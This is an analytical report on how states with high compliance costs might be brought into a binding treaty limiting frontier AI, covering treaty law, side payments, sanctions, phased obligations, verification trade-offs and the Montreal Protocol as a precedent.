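# Bringing States with High Compliance Costs into a Binding AI Safety Treaty

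## When a state consents to a treaty, and how costs enter the decision

A binding AI safety treaty would commit states under international law to limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. One common proposal is a ceiling on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run such systems). As of October 2026, states appear not to have concluded such a treaty. Evidence on whether they would do so comes from older treaties on other subjects, formal models, and governments' public positions.

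Limits on frontier AI would burden some states more than others. A country that hosts leading AI companies would give up revenue, growth and perhaps military advantage, while a country without them would give up very little and still enjoy whatever safety the treaty brought. A state's compliance cost is everything it gives up by obeying the treaty, including money, strategic position, secrecy and administrative effort. A high-cost state is one whose compliance cost is large compared with what it expects to gain. Nobody can order such a state to join, but other states can offer it a side payment (money, technology, market access or security in return for joining), threaten it with a sanction for staying out, or give it a phased obligation, under which its duties begin later than everyone else's.

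### Consent in treaty law

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980, sets out the rules on consent. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without its consent, and under Article 35, an outside state takes on an obligation only by accepting it expressly and in writing. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a party that rejects an amendment stays bound only by the unamended text. A compute ceiling would need frequent revision, and under this default a state with high compliance costs could refuse each tightening as freely as it could have refused the original.

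States usually agree to a treaty in stages. Signature binds a state only if the treaty or the negotiators give it that effect; otherwise the state consents later, by ratification. In between, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not become a party. The United States signed the Vienna Convention itself in April 1970, and the President asked the Senate for its advice and consent nineteen months later, according to the letter of transmittal in the Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971). Costs can therefore enter the decision twice, first when a government considers signing and again when a legislature, which may be closer to the industries that would pay, considers ratification.

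A state can also consent to only part of a treaty by making a reservation, a unilateral statement on joining that excludes or modifies the effect of certain provisions for that state. Negotiators may prohibit reservations, and Article 19 rules out any that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 20, a reservation needs every party's acceptance if the treaty is among a limited number of states and each one's consent depends on all of them applying it in full. A compute ceiling among a few leading AI states would probably meet those conditions, so a high-cost state could hardly use a reservation to exempt itself from the ceiling.

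A state may withdraw from a treaty as its terms allow, or with the consent of all parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits withdrawal only where the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 62 lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances as a ground for withdrawal, but only under narrow conditions.

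Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, applied these rules to a hypothetical compute ceiling signed by the NATO members and China. He expects states to prefer an agreement they can plausibly leave, because their assessment of AI may change quickly. His test case is a non-member that acquires enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building the facilities to use them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which is shorter than most of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. A short notice period limits what a high-cost state can lose by joining, but it also makes that state's membership worth less to the others, because they would be paying for restraint that could end on four months' notice.

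Under Article 52, a treaty is void if its conclusion was procured by a threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. The International Law Commission, which prepared the text, discussed economic pressure in its 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*. Some members wanted the article to cover other forms of pressure, such as "a threat to strangle the economy of a country", but the Commission limited it to force and left the exact scope of that term to later interpretation of the Charter.

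The conference that adopted the convention in 1969 also passed a declaration condemning the use of military, political or economic pressure to coerce a state into a treaty (United Nations, 1969). The declaration is part of the conference's Final Act, not the convention, and it does not void treaties made under such pressure.

Unlawful force invalidates a state's consent to a treaty, but the threat of lost trade does not clearly do so. Under Article 34, members cannot impose a duty on non-parties, so any sanction on non-parties must be something the members do themselves, such as refusing to trade in certain goods, as the members of the ozone treaty did.

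### The participation condition and the deterrence condition

For a government that has put a value on everything at stake, joining makes sense when

benefit inside − compliance cost + side payment ≥ benefit outside − sanction.

This is the participation condition. The right-hand side is the state's outside payoff, which is what it gets by staying out, given what the others then do. A state outside the treaty usually still gets some benefit. If other states restrain their AI developers and the risk of a global accident falls, it also falls for the outsider, which bears none of the compliance costs. Economists call this free-riding.

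All of these quantities are the government's own estimates. A government that thinks the dangers of frontier AI are exaggerated will estimate a small benefit from the treaty, and its decision will look the same as that of a government facing a very high cost. Evidence about the risk can therefore partly substitute for a side payment, but only if the government is willing to believe it.

A state's decision to obey a treaty is separate from its decision to join. The deterrence condition requires that obeying be worth at least as much to a member state as cheating in secret. Whether this condition holds depends on verification (the inspections, declarations and technical checks by which parties learn whether others obey) and on what happens to a state caught cheating. Under Article 60 of the United Nations convention, the default penalty for a material breach is that the other parties may, by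 unanimous agreement, suspend or terminate the treaty. A sanction on non-parties is different because it falls on states that never joined and broke no promise. A treaty that punishes only its own members gives a reluctant state another reason to stay out. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) argued that a new climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance.

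### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how the instruments work. Three states, A, B and C, consider a treaty. If all three join, each gains 10. If only A and B join, each of the three still gains 4. Compliance costs are 2 for A, 4 for B and 14 for C.

C nets 10 − 14 = −4 inside the treaty and 4 outside it, so it needs a payment of 8 to consent. C's entry raises A's net payoff from 2 to 8 and B's from 0 to 6, a combined gain of 12. A and B can therefore pay C 8 and have 4 left over. That 4 is the joint gain, the change in the three states' total payoff when C joins.

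Now suppose A and B spend 1 in total to threaten C with a sanction that would cost it 5 if it stayed out of the treaty. C's outside payoff drops from 4 to −1, and the price of its consent falls to 3. The sanction shifts 5 units of burden to C from A and B, who would otherwise have paid them, without improving the treaty.

Delaying C's duties can lead to the same price. Suppose the delay lowers C's cost from 14 to 8 but makes the treaty a little less effective, so that each state gains 9 instead of 10. C then nets 1 inside the treaty and 4 outside, so its price for joining is again 3. This time the joint gain rises, from 4 to 7, because the delay saves C 6 and reduces the three states' combined benefit by 3. If the delay had reduced each state's benefit by 3, the total loss of 9 would have exceeded C's saving.

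Finally, if C's cost rises to 19, C nets −9 inside the treaty and needs a payment of 13 to join. A and B gain only 12 from its entry, so they are unwilling to pay enough to win its consent. Adding the sanction lowers the required payment to 8. A and B can then pay C, cover the sanction's cost of 1, and still gain 3. C joins and ends at −1, whereas it would have had 4 without the threat.

| Case | C inside | C outside | Price of consent | Gain to A and B before any payment | Joint gain |
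|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's cost is 14 | −4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Same, with a sanction of 5 | −4 | −1 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Same, with delay and no sanction | 1 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| C's cost is 19 | −9 | 4 | 13 | 12 | −1 |
| Same, with a sanction of 5 | −9 | −1 | 8 | 11 | −2 |

*The joint gain compares each treaty with a world in which C stays out and nobody sanctions it.*

Payments can win consent only where there is a joint gain, since the payers will not give more than they receive, but sanctions can win it even where there is none. In the fourth row, a sanction of 13 would bring in C without any payment and leave the three states together worse off than if C had been left alone. A high-cost state's decision to join under threat is therefore no evidence that its joining did more good than harm. However, the sums count only what these three states gain and lose. If the treaty also protected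 people in other countries or future generations, it could still be worth having despite a negative joint gain for its members.

C may doubt that A and B will carry out a threatened sanction, a weakness that the table does not show. Once C has refused to join, imposing the sanction may reduce A and B's own trade and gain them nothing. Barrett made this objection to strong trade restrictions in climate treaties, which in his view may lack both credibility and legitimacy. If C does not believe the threat, its price for joining returns to what it was without the sanction.

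The example also shows that a payment large enough to satisfy the participation condition does not help satisfy the deterrence condition unless the payers can withhold it. In the first row, C joins and receives 8. If C obeys, it ends with 10 − 14 + 8 = 4. If it secretly ignores its duties, the treaty works no better than if C had stayed out, so C gets a benefit of 4, bears no compliance cost and keeps the 8. Its total is then 12, which is 8 more than it gets by obeying. If the only penalty is losing the payment, the others must be certain to catch C in time to withhold the money. With an even chance of detection, the penalty would have to be worth 16.

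The parties must also agree on how much C gets. Any payment between 8 and 12 leaves everyone at least as well off as before, and C would like 12. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon models states that first bargain over a deal and then enforce it in a repeated prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. When states care a great deal about the future, enforcement is easier because a cheater has more to lose. But these states also have more reason to delay agreement and hold out for better terms, since they expect to live with those terms for longer. By this reasoning, a permanent AI treaty would be easier to enforce than a short one but harder to agree on.

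### Why self-enforcing coalitions tend to be small

So far A and B have stayed in the treaty whatever happened. Most of the theory, which developed around environmental agreements from the late 1980s, drops that assumption. It starts from the premise that no outside authority enforces a treaty among states, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that every member must prefer staying to leaving.

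*Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco 1991, 1993) applies two tests to an agreement. It is profitable if its members do better with it than without it. It is stable if nobody has an incentive to free-ride, which is usually defined to mean that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Many profitable agreements are not stable.

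Another invented example shows why. Ten identical states can each restrain themselves at a cost of 10, and each state's restraint brings a benefit of 4 to all ten, itself included. No state will act alone, because it would bear a cost of 10 for a benefit of 4. If all ten act, each gets 40 − 10 = 30. But a state that leaves the group still gets 36 from the other nine and bears no cost, so it leaves. The same incentive to leave exists in every smaller group down to four states.

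Members stop leaving once three remain. Each then gets a benefit of 12 at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 2. If one of them left, the other two would each get 8 at a cost of 10, so they would give up and the leaver would get nothing. The treaty is therefore stable at three members, while the seven outsiders each get 12 at no cost. With a hundred states instead of ten, the stable treaty would still have three members.

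Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similarly bleak result in two different models, finding that such agreements can do little to improve on having none when many countries share the resource. The first model determines the number of signatories, the terms and the actions of non-signatories together. The second treats the treaty as an endlessly repeated game in which threats must survive renegotiation, so states cannot rely on a punishment they would later agree to call off.

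A stable group can be larger than three. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but what counts as small depends on the problem. For some problems three countries are too many, while for others even 200 count as small. In the calculation above, the stable number is the cost divided by the benefit per state, rounded up. If there are 200 states and that benefit falls from 4 to 0.055, 182 of them will sign. Each member then nets only 0.01, so a treaty can have many signatories and still achieve almost nothing.

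*Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts this "small stable coalitions" thesis with a rival thesis that a stable coalition of all countries is possible. Whether a state stays depends largely on what it expects the others to do after it leaves. In the calculation above, the other nine keep cooperating, so a state gains by leaving. In the models behind the rival thesis, a state expects cooperation among the rest to collapse if it leaves. It would then get 0 instead of 36, so all ten stay.

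But to carry out the threat, the nine remaining states would have to give up the 26 each could have by continuing. The legal default does not help them either. Under Article 55 of the United Nations convention, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because membership falls below the number needed to start it, unless negotiators write a different rule. The International Law Commission cited the Convention on the Political Rights of Women as an example of a treaty with such a rule. It lapses if withdrawals leave fewer than six parties.

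The collapse may be more credible for frontier AI. Few states are close to the leading edge, and if one of them left, the others might well refuse to hold back without it. They would then resemble the group of three, in which every member knows that its own departure ends the arrangement. This gives some hope of keeping a treaty among the leading states once they have one, but it does not make it easier to get them to join.

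### Payments among unequal states

Members lose so much when other states stay out that they might pay them to join. In the example of ten states with three members, a fourth state gets 12 outside and would get 16 − 10 = 6 inside, so it needs a payment of 6 to join. The three members can easily afford this, because each would rise from 2 to 6, a total gain of 12. If each pays 2, it is left with 4. But once there are four members, any of the original three can get 12 by leaving while the others carry on, so the larger treaty falls apart even though the payment was affordable.

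This is why Carraro and Siniscalco concluded that self-financed transfers can enlarge a coalition only when combined with some form of commitment. With enough commitment, transfers can even bring in every country. Petrakis and Xepapadeas (1993), in *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, assumed that a group of environmentally conscious countries was committed and looked for the conditions under which those countries could fund the participation of less willing ones. Both papers are weakest on where the commitment would come from, since a state that can be trusted never to leave is close to what the theory set out to explain. Carraro was later more doubtful. In *The Structure of International Environmental Agreements* (1998), he judged it quite unlikely that all countries would sign an agreement, even with transfers and negotiations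 that link several issues.

Differences between states can help cooperation, because they give states something to trade. Dong surveyed the literature in *Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries* and found that payments hardly help when countries are identical and often help when they are not, though he saw no general theorem. Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, allowed any kind and degree of difference in benefits and costs and concluded that asymmetry can be an asset to cooperation. The intuition is that a state that gains a great deal from a treaty can pay one that gains little, which creates a surplus that identical states could not get.

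Whether side payments can increase cooperation depends on how the states differ. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, analyzed one case in which countries differ only in the cost of cutting pollution and another in which they differ only in the damage they suffer from it. Without side payments, neither difference had an important effect on the extent of cooperation. With payments, differences in damage could matter, but differences in cost still had no important effect. AI is very different from pollution, but the result suggests that a gap in compliance costs is not enough for payments to increase cooperation. Some states would also have to value the reduction in risk much more than others and be rich enough to pay for it.

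The payers also have a free-rider problem. In *Modesty pays*, Finus (2004) lists it among the reasons why transfers disappoint, and points to large backlogs of payments under the few environmental treaties that provide for them. In the three-state example, A and B each gain 6 from C's entry, and C's price is 8. Neither would gain by paying that alone, so each has a reason to contribute, knowing that C will otherwise stay out. If a sanction or a delay cuts the price to 3, either would gain even by paying the whole sum, which tempts each to wait for the other.

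These models assume that an outsider gains only the cleaner air that others pay for, which fits AI badly. Carraro and Siniscalco found large stable coalitions where countries' environments depend little on one another, or where the harm a country suffers from foreign emissions barely depends on its own emissions. Under those conditions, one country's restraint gives its neighbours little reason to pollute more. Restraint in AI could give other states more reason to build, because a state that continues when the leaders stop moves closer to the lead, and the lead may be worth more when it is uncontested. C's outside payoff would then rise as the treaty among the others grew stricter, and C would need to be offered more to consent.

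## What limits on frontier AI would cost different states

In the examples so far, a state's compliance cost was a single number. For a treaty on frontier AI, the cost has at least five parts: lost strategic position, forgone revenue and investment, secrets exposed by verification, administrative effort and, for states that make chips, lost sales. These parts fall on different states, and their size depends on what the treaty requires.

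### Strategic position

Since 2023, American companies have built every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of what AI models can do. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, in data through December 2025. By contrast, Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity.

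Both findings can be right, because a small difference in scores may take months to close. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at intervals, so the estimated lag also depends on whether one compares a trailing model with the frontier model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth trend line. If the United States stopped, China might take longer than seven months to close a seven-month lag, since it may advance more slowly than the United States did. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal model of a pause, assumes a follower that is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up.

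On that assumption, the United States would lose its lead about a year after stopping alone. If both countries stopped, it would keep the lead but could not extend it or turn it into the military and economic advantage it hoped for.

China could object that the same limit would hold it in second place. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. An older Epoch AI estimate, covering large chip clusters in May 2025, put China's share at 15%. The Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory chips.

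Whether the United States or China has the stronger complaint depends on the form of the limit. A cap on the size of any single training run, set above what Chinese companies can now manage, would restrain only American companies and let China catch up. A freeze on each country's total compute would preserve an American lead of about seven to one. Even under a freeze, the two governments could disagree about which was giving up more, because each would compare the treaty with the future it expected without one. The United States might expect export controls to widen the gap, and China might expect its own chip industry to close it, so each could see the freeze as a concession to the other.

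States that mainly use AI have no lead to lose, but they worry about access. Chatham House, a British policy institute, reports that this worry has made middle powers less keen on strict rules, and that many developing countries care more about getting infrastructure and computing resources than about writing their own regulations. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give these states some protection. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have lagged the best closed models by only four months on average since January 2026.

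### Revenue, investment and chip sales

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A limit that made data centres less valuable would therefore hurt American companies first. Chatham House cites industry estimates that put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion. Epoch AI, using a broader measure, describes AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year. China has much less revenue at stake. Its six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

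A treaty would put these sums at risk but would destroy only part of them. Epoch AI believes that most AI compute does not go to the frontier developers, so a ceiling on the largest training runs could leave most data centres free for other work. But the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, and the ceiling would then affect more of the investment.

Credible estimates of the monetary cost of a halt are hard to find. Finke assumes that governments expect unrestricted AI development to increase economic growth substantially and sustainably, but he puts no figure on the loss. Chatham House cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will raise productivity by only about 0.5% over ten years. If he is right, a halt would reduce growth only slightly, especially since existing systems could stay in use. Either way, AI is harder to give up than most weapons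 because it has so many civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that states do not want to limit valuable civilian uses of dual-use technology generally.

Chip-making states would face a more direct loss. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide doubles every nine months, and a compute ceiling would slow or end that growth. Taiwan would lose sales although it has no leading AI developer of its own, and it might not have a seat at the negotiations because most states do not recognise it.

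A milder treaty could benefit American chip suppliers. The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that if buyers could prove how they used the chips, American suppliers might earn more than they do under bans on whole countries. Some forms of verification would also require data centres to replace insecure chips, which would bring suppliers new orders.

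### Secrets that inspectors would see

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspectors may learn more than they need to know. The usual explanation for the rarity of arms control is that states fear secret cheating. But a state can remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors, so the paper asks why states so often refuse.

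In their model, one state monitors another that could arm. An agreement has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must make detection likely enough that cheating is not worthwhile, which is a version of the deterrence condition. It must also reveal little enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it learns by attacking or building up its own forces. Suppose deterring a state from cheating requires a 60% chance of detection, but inspections that give more than a 40% chance would expose it to attack. No level of access then meets both requirements, even though both states would gain from a deal.

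The problem disappears if satellites and spies can detect cheating without inspections, or if inspections reveal nothing of military value. In the second case, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the states can raise the chance of detection as far as they need.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how depleted its stocks of war material were. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors' visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection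 teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

The third case, from the Cold War, is more encouraging. Early American proposals for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles would have let inspectors go almost anywhere at any time, and both sides came to see this as too dangerous. Negotiators settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

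The cases show that fear of exposure was a problem in each rivalry, and the arms races in these periods account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That share doesn't measure how often this fear caused arms control to fail, and earlier scholars gave more weight to domestic politics.

AI is a difficult case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria, under which inspections are riskier when the restricted activity resembles civilian work, can take place at many sites or shares a building with other secrets. Large data centres are easy to see, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to tell what the chips are doing from outward signs such as power consumption. To find out, inspectors would need evidence about models, data and code, which are what a rival would most want to steal.

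Baker and colleagues describe ways to check these things confidentially, such as chip security features and devices that intercept data passing between chips. Many of these tools have yet to be built or stress-tested. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, though how well they would work is unclear. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, but more access means more exposure. They recommend building AI data centres apart from sensitive military sites to reduce that exposure.

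Both leading states have reason to fear exposing their secrets. The United States has the more advanced models to protect. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept rules that give third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. China may also want to hide its smuggled chips, since an honest declaration of its chips would reveal how well it had evaded export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's compute. It does not expect smuggling to close the gap with the American cloud companies.

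Coe and Vaynman suggest one remedy, a third-party monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. It would work only if both sides trusted the monitor to be impartial and to keep what it saw confidential.

### Administrative capacity and enforcement in China

Even rich governments spend little on overseeing AI compared with what companies spend on building it. Chatham House notes that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years and that the European Union allocated €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act. These are budgets for particular institutions, not estimates of what a treaty's testing rules would cost. Regulators mostly lack the computing power and staff to evaluate frontier models independently, so they rely on what developers tell them.

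Even a country without frontier developers might have limits to enforce. Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined violator could spread one large training run over several clusters of about 5,000 chips, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres. A poor country that hosted a few such centres would then need to register the chips and check how their owners used them, mostly to reassure other states.

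China has capable agencies, but it would find it harder to convince other states that they enforce the rules. Its regulators answer to a political leadership that also wants a strong AI industry, and they can hardly resist if the leadership's priorities change. Local officials do much of the daily enforcement, but they gain from growth and investment and may see an AI company as a regional champion. Between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported air pollution emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local governments.

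Other states would therefore discount a Chinese regulator's assurance that a company had obeyed the treaty. China could make up for this by admitting more foreign inspectors, which would expose more secrets, or by having the central government police its provinces and companies more closely, which would take political effort. Either step would make credible compliance more burdensome, even if China's leaders intend to comply.

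China's civil nuclear industry suggests that a regulator can be credible without being independent. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the industry alongside two Chinese agencies within Party-led ministries, and most observers consider the system a success. It relies on technical competence and outside checks. AI would be harder to supervise this way because chips, unlike reactors, are small, numerous and easy to move. The United States would also have to change, since its government, according to Chatham House, prefers to shield the industry from any regulation.

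### From incident reports to a halt

A duty to report serious incidents would be a light burden. Companies would have to admit failures, and each government would need an office to receive the reports. Mandatory testing and licensing would be a heavier burden, because they could delay releases and would give someone outside the company access to its models. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring developers to test, before deploying a new model widely, how much it would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction.

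To enforce a compute ceiling, governments would also have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Finke points out that such a ceiling would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve AI. A full halt would therefore have to restrict research as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would do this, citing an estimate that a single invention, the transformer architecture behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. The paper accepts that a halt might last for decades. It concedes that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but says this might not be enough.

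Stricter obligations also require more intrusive verification. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because cheating on a ban shifts the balance of power more. A secret training run would likewise give a state a larger advantage if all the others had stopped training.

| Obligation | Leading developer | Follower | Chip suppliers | States that mainly use AI | States with little regulatory capacity |
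|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Low: reveals failures | Low to moderate: reveals failures to a rival | Very low | Very low | Low: needs a reporting office |
| Testing and licensing | Moderate: slower releases, access to models | Moderate to high: access to models, distrust of its regulators | Low, or a gain if export controls loosen | Low: new models arrive later | Moderate: needs outside expertise |
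| Compute ceiling | High: cannot extend its lead | High if national totals are frozen, lower if only single training runs are capped | High: lost growth in sales | Moderate: harder to build an industry of its own | Moderate to high: must track chips |
| Halt | Very high: loses the use of its lead and investment | Very high: stays behind, with intrusive inspections | Very high: demand may collapse | Moderate: forgoes future benefits | High: must also police research |

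*These rankings are qualitative judgements, not measurements.*

The cost of a halt depends on its length, but perhaps less than one would expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer whose compute keeps growing during a pause, so that it moves faster afterwards than it would have done at the same stage without one. Suppose its compute doubles every nine months and it pauses for twelve. If it would otherwise have reached some milestone 18 months after the pause began, the model's formula gives a new date *t* such that

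2^(*t*/9) = 2^(18/9) + 2^(12/9) − 1 ≈ 5.52,

or about 22 months. The developer is only four months late, even on the model's assumption that it learned nothing while it waited. This saving depends on the treaty letting companies keep adding chips. It also has a danger, which the paper attributes to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: unused compute could make AI advance very quickly once the agreement ended.

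### How beliefs about the danger change the price

A government that expects an AI race to end in catastrophe gives up less by stopping, because it sees less value in racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely has a value of 1, and *C* is the harm that both states would suffer from an uncontrolled system. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The expected harm is therefore 0.15 if *C* is 1, but 1.5 if *C* is 10, which is more than the value of winning safely.

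In this model, the leader and the follower stop racing at different values of *C*. Sometimes the danger is great enough for the leader to pause but not for the follower, which sees a chance to overtake. In other situations, each state would pause if it were sure the other would too, but they lack that trust. The incentive to race is strongest when the two are nearly level, and it weakens when winning brings less of an advantage.

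The model shows that a moratorium could be in both states' interest, but not that the states are close to a moratorium. The paper has not been peer reviewed and assumes that a pause removes the risk entirely. Much of its evidence that people increasingly fear uncontrolled AI is open letters and opinion polls, which reveal little about what governments believe.

Monetary estimates of the harm are rough. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) values one scenario, in which a shutdown leads to decades of economic dislocation, at $16.7 trillion. This figure, which the paper describes as conservative, is based on the fall in world output during the first three years of the Great Depression. A treaty that lowered the probability of this outcome by one percentage point would be worth $167 billion to the world, but each government would count only its own country's share of that benefit.

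Fear of the danger can also make inspections more acceptable. Finke argues that states accepted unprecedented international inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they believed strongly in the danger of nuclear war. Chatham House suggests that binding rules on AI may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore, just as the Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety. But a crisis might not convince every government equally. Judging by Roussel and colleagues' model, if it alarmed only the leading state, the follower might keep racing while the leader paused.

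## The ozone treaty: payments, trade restrictions and delay used together

A crisis of this kind led to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, could break down the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the protocol in September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989.

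The industrial countries that made most of the world's CFCs joined the ozone treaty early. China and India stayed out at first, but they and every other member state of the United Nations eventually joined. Members used trade restrictions and delay from the start and added payments through a fund in 1990, which makes the treaty the closest precedent for using all three with states that have high compliance costs.

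### What China and India stood to lose

Neither country used much CFC per person in the 1980s, but both expected to use far more as their people bought refrigerators. The treaty would make that growth more expensive. They also stood to gain less from it than richer northern countries did, because the health risk that most alarmed those countries was skin cancer, which is much rarer among people with darker skin.

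China had the larger industry to convert, producing about 50,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1990s compared with about 23,000 in India (India Environment Portal, *To fix the hole*). Both countries also worried that they might have to buy refrigerants, or the right to make them, from abroad if they gave up CFCs, because Western chemical companies were developing the substitutes. When governments met in London in June 1990 to revise the treaty, they argued for several days over how developing countries would get the new technology (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

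The treaty's members badly wanted China and India to join. The two countries had 37% of the world's population, and if their CFC use had risen to Western levels, it could have offset much of the members' cuts.

### Trade restrictions on non-parties

*Article 4*, in the current text published by the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, requires members to restrict trade with states outside the treaty (non-parties). Members had to ban imports of CFCs and halons (gases for fighting fires) from non-parties by 1 January 1990, and exports to them by 1 January 1993. They also had to list products containing these substances and then ban imports of those products from non-parties, although a member could opt out by objecting to the list. Members must discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and may not support such exports with new subsidies, credits or insurance.

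A country that bought all its CFCs abroad would lose its supply by staying out of the treaty. China and India made their own, so the trade restrictions mainly threatened their exports. An Indian company could still sell a CFC refrigerator at home, but it would lose access to a growing share of foreign markets.

Members may still trade normally with a state outside the treaty if it has submitted data showing that it fully complies with the controls and a meeting of the parties finds that it does. The restrictions therefore penalize states for rejecting the controls rather than for declining to sign, which makes them easier to defend as fair.

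Article 4 also penalizes states that refuse later amendments. A state that has not accepted the controls on a substance counts as a non-party for trade in that substance. For substances already controlled, members can speed up the cuts through an "adjustment", which binds all of them without new ratifications. Similar rules could keep a compute ceiling up to date, but they would make a state with high compliance costs more cautious about joining, because the other members could raise those costs later.

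### Ten more years for developing countries

The 1987 text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, let a developing country comply ten years later than other countries if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year. It had to stay below that level during the delay. Its later cuts would be calculated from its average consumption in 1995–1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower.

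This was a generous limit for large, poor countries. With over 1.1 billion people, China could have consumed about 330,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, more than six times what it produced in the late 1990s. India, with about 850 million people in 1990, could have consumed about 255,000 tonnes, eleven times its later production. The base years also gave both countries a reason to let consumption grow until 1997, since a higher average would make the first cuts easier.

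The gap between the two timetables later widened. In London, members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, which put the deadline for developing countries at 2010. The industrial countries then brought their deadline forward to 1996, so developing countries had fourteen more years than they did. By then manufacturers elsewhere had developed the substitutes and learned how to use them, which made conversion cheaper.

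Delay alone would have been a risky way to win consent. A country that spent the extra years building CFC factories would have had more to scrap when the delay ended, and more reason to ask for another. Payments for early conversion helped prevent this.

### How the fund priced compliance

In 1987, members promised to help developing countries obtain substitutes and finance for them, but named no sum. At the London meeting of 27–29 June 1990, members agreed to create a fund for this purpose. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8* established an interim financial mechanism for 1991–1993 and required contributions to be additional to existing aid. *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the treaty, puts the fund at $240 million, made up of a basic $160 million and up to $80 million more as China and India joined, or about $40 million for each.

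Each donor's share followed the scale used for United Nations dues, capped at 25%, according to InforMEA's *Multilateral Fund for the Financial Mechanism*. The United States therefore owed at most $60 million over three years. The fixed scale also made donors less tempted to wait for others to pay.

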